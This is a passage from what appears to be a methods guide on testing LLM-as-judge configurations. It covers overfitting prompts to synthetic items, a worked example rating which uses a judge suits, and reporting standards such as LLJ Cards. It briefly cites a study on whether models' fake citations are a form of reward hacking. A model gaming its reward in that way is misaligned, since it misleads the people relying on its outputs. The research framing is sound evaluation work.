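A failed test rules out one judge configuration for one use. The tester can change the prompt or the model, but this creates a new judge, so the tester should start again from the first test with newly constructed items. If the old items are reused, the new prompt may suit only those items. Dev and colleagues saw something similar when software tuned their prompts on synthetic answers. On real student essays, GPT-4o's average error was 12% of the scale with the ordinary rubric and 33% with the tuned prompt. They suggest that the software had fitted the prompt too closely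 to the synthetic answers.

That result also supports the objection that performance on constructed items does not predict performance on real ones. Testing in this order allows for that objection because it uses constructed items mainly to reject judges. A judge that passes still has to be tested on real items with human scores before anyone relies on it.

The conventional limits can also reject a judge that is better than the alternative. Dev and colleagues compared their best autograder with three non-expert graders on each of two tasks. Its average error was 3 percentage points lower on student essays and 1.5 points lower on biology answers, though the biology difference could be due to chance. If the alternative is similar graders, the judge's imperfections are not a reason to reject it. The comparison still requires a test, and the alternatives should include doing nothing. In the table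 recognition study, doing nothing meant keeping the first version, which was the better choice on the financial tables.

### The running example

The judge in the running example returned a usable score on all 20 requests, but with so few requests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. A single score has a margin of error of about one point, so whether the judge passes the test on repeats depends on how the scores will be used. The clone test does not apply, because this judge scores one answer at a time.

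On the ladder, the judge's sensitivity was 62.5% between neighbours, below the 75% limit, and 92% between answers four elements apart. The judge passes the score distribution test despite the clustering of its scores, because no single score makes up more than half of the total. The result of the offset test depends on the pass mark, because the judge's average score is correct at eight elements but too high for weaker answers.

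| Use | Fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Screening out very weak answers | Provisionally | The answer with two elements always scored below 7, and the others never did |
| Ordering answers at least four elements apart | Provisionally | The better answer scored higher at least 92% of the time |
| Passing answers with eight or more elements | No | The answer with six elements scored 8 half the time |
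| Picking the best of several good answers | No | From four elements upwards, neighbours tied half the time |
| Tracking improvement over time | Direction only | Going from six elements to eight added only half a point |
| Ranking chatbots by average score | Only if their answers vary about equally | The judge overrates weak answers much more than strong ones |
| Training a model | No | The same improvement earns very different rewards, and no test has checked what else the judge rewards |

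The judge's average scores put all five answers in the right order, so it is easy to miss that they can still rank chatbots wrongly. Suppose half of one chatbot's answers have two elements and half have ten. They deserve an average of 6, and the judge gives them 6.75. Another chatbot's answers all have four elements. They deserve a 4, but the judge gives them a 7, so the worse chatbot ranks higher.

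The evidence for the two provisional uses comes from one answer at each level of quality. This is enough to justify testing a larger set of answers of graded quality and having people score a sample, but not yet using the scores for real decisions.

### After a pass

Passing a test can create false confidence, even when the tester set the passing rule in advance. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used an automatic verifier to check references written by language models. An LLM judge then reviewed the references that the verifier had called fabricated or unverifiable, and could declare them real. Before being used at scale, the judge had to reach at least 90% agreement with labels that a person had assigned without seeing the results. It reached 96%.

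But this check could not distinguish the system from a judge that called every reference real. A second check covered each type of verdict separately. The judge was right in 43 of 45 cases where it had overruled the verifier. But it never saw the references that the verifier had accepted, and of 20 such references, only 12 were real. Only one person labelled the references, so the study could not measure how often a second person would have disagreed.

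Simulating the rule could have revealed the first problem before any labelling. The simulated bad judges should include one that always gives the most common verdict. If that judge passes, the sample needs more items that deserve the other verdicts.

A passing result also stops being valid when the judge configuration changes, and it may not apply to another task. In *Reliability without Validity*, judges' ranks changed by as many as 14 places between benchmarks. Users should repeat the tests for each new task and after any known change, and use anchor items to catch unannounced changes. Frequent changes make an expensive validation study less worthwhile and a short test that users can repeat in an afternoon more useful.

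### What to report

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way to document an LLM judge, using 45 questions divided into five groups called cards.

| Card | What it records |
|---|---|
| Context | The task, the items, the audience and the known risks |
| Evaluation criteria | What the scores should measure, how the criteria were chosen and what they leave out |
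| Prototyping | The trial items, the configurations tried, the tests of reliability and validity, and the rule for stopping |
| Pipeline | The model version, settings, full prompt, cost and calculation of the final score |
| Evaluation | The evidence for the scores, their limits, possible harms and plans for testing again |

The prototyping card comes closest to the procedure described above. Chehbouni and colleagues recommend running a small trial before paying for full-scale scoring, using a mix of randomly chosen items and items chosen to be difficult. They also ask users to disclose the models and prompts they rejected. This matters because when many configurations are tried on a small set, the best result may be partly due to luck. They set no universal pass mark, since what counts as good enough depends on the task.

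Chehbouni and colleagues based the cards on existing research on measurement, summarising, safety training and data labelling, but they did not test whether filling in the cards leads to better judges. A completed card also doesn't prove much by itself, because a user can fully describe a weak test.

Under Zhu and Zhang's 24-item checklist, researchers should also report the judge's noise, the gaps between items, the simulated pass rates of the acceptance rule and the date they fixed that rule, and write "unmeasured" for anything nobody has measured. The checklist also includes testing whether the hosting service applies each important setting. Zhu and Zhang found four cases in which a service behaved differently from its documentation, including one in which it exceeded a stated limit on reply length by a factor of 39.

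A small team can report the essentials in a paragraph. For the judge in the running example, the team would give the full configuration and the date, and state that the test used five constructed answers with four repeats each. They would report the within-item standard deviation of 0.52, the sensitivity at each gap and the average error at each level of quality. They would also list the uses that the results rule out, and state that the judge's accuracy on real answers was not measured.
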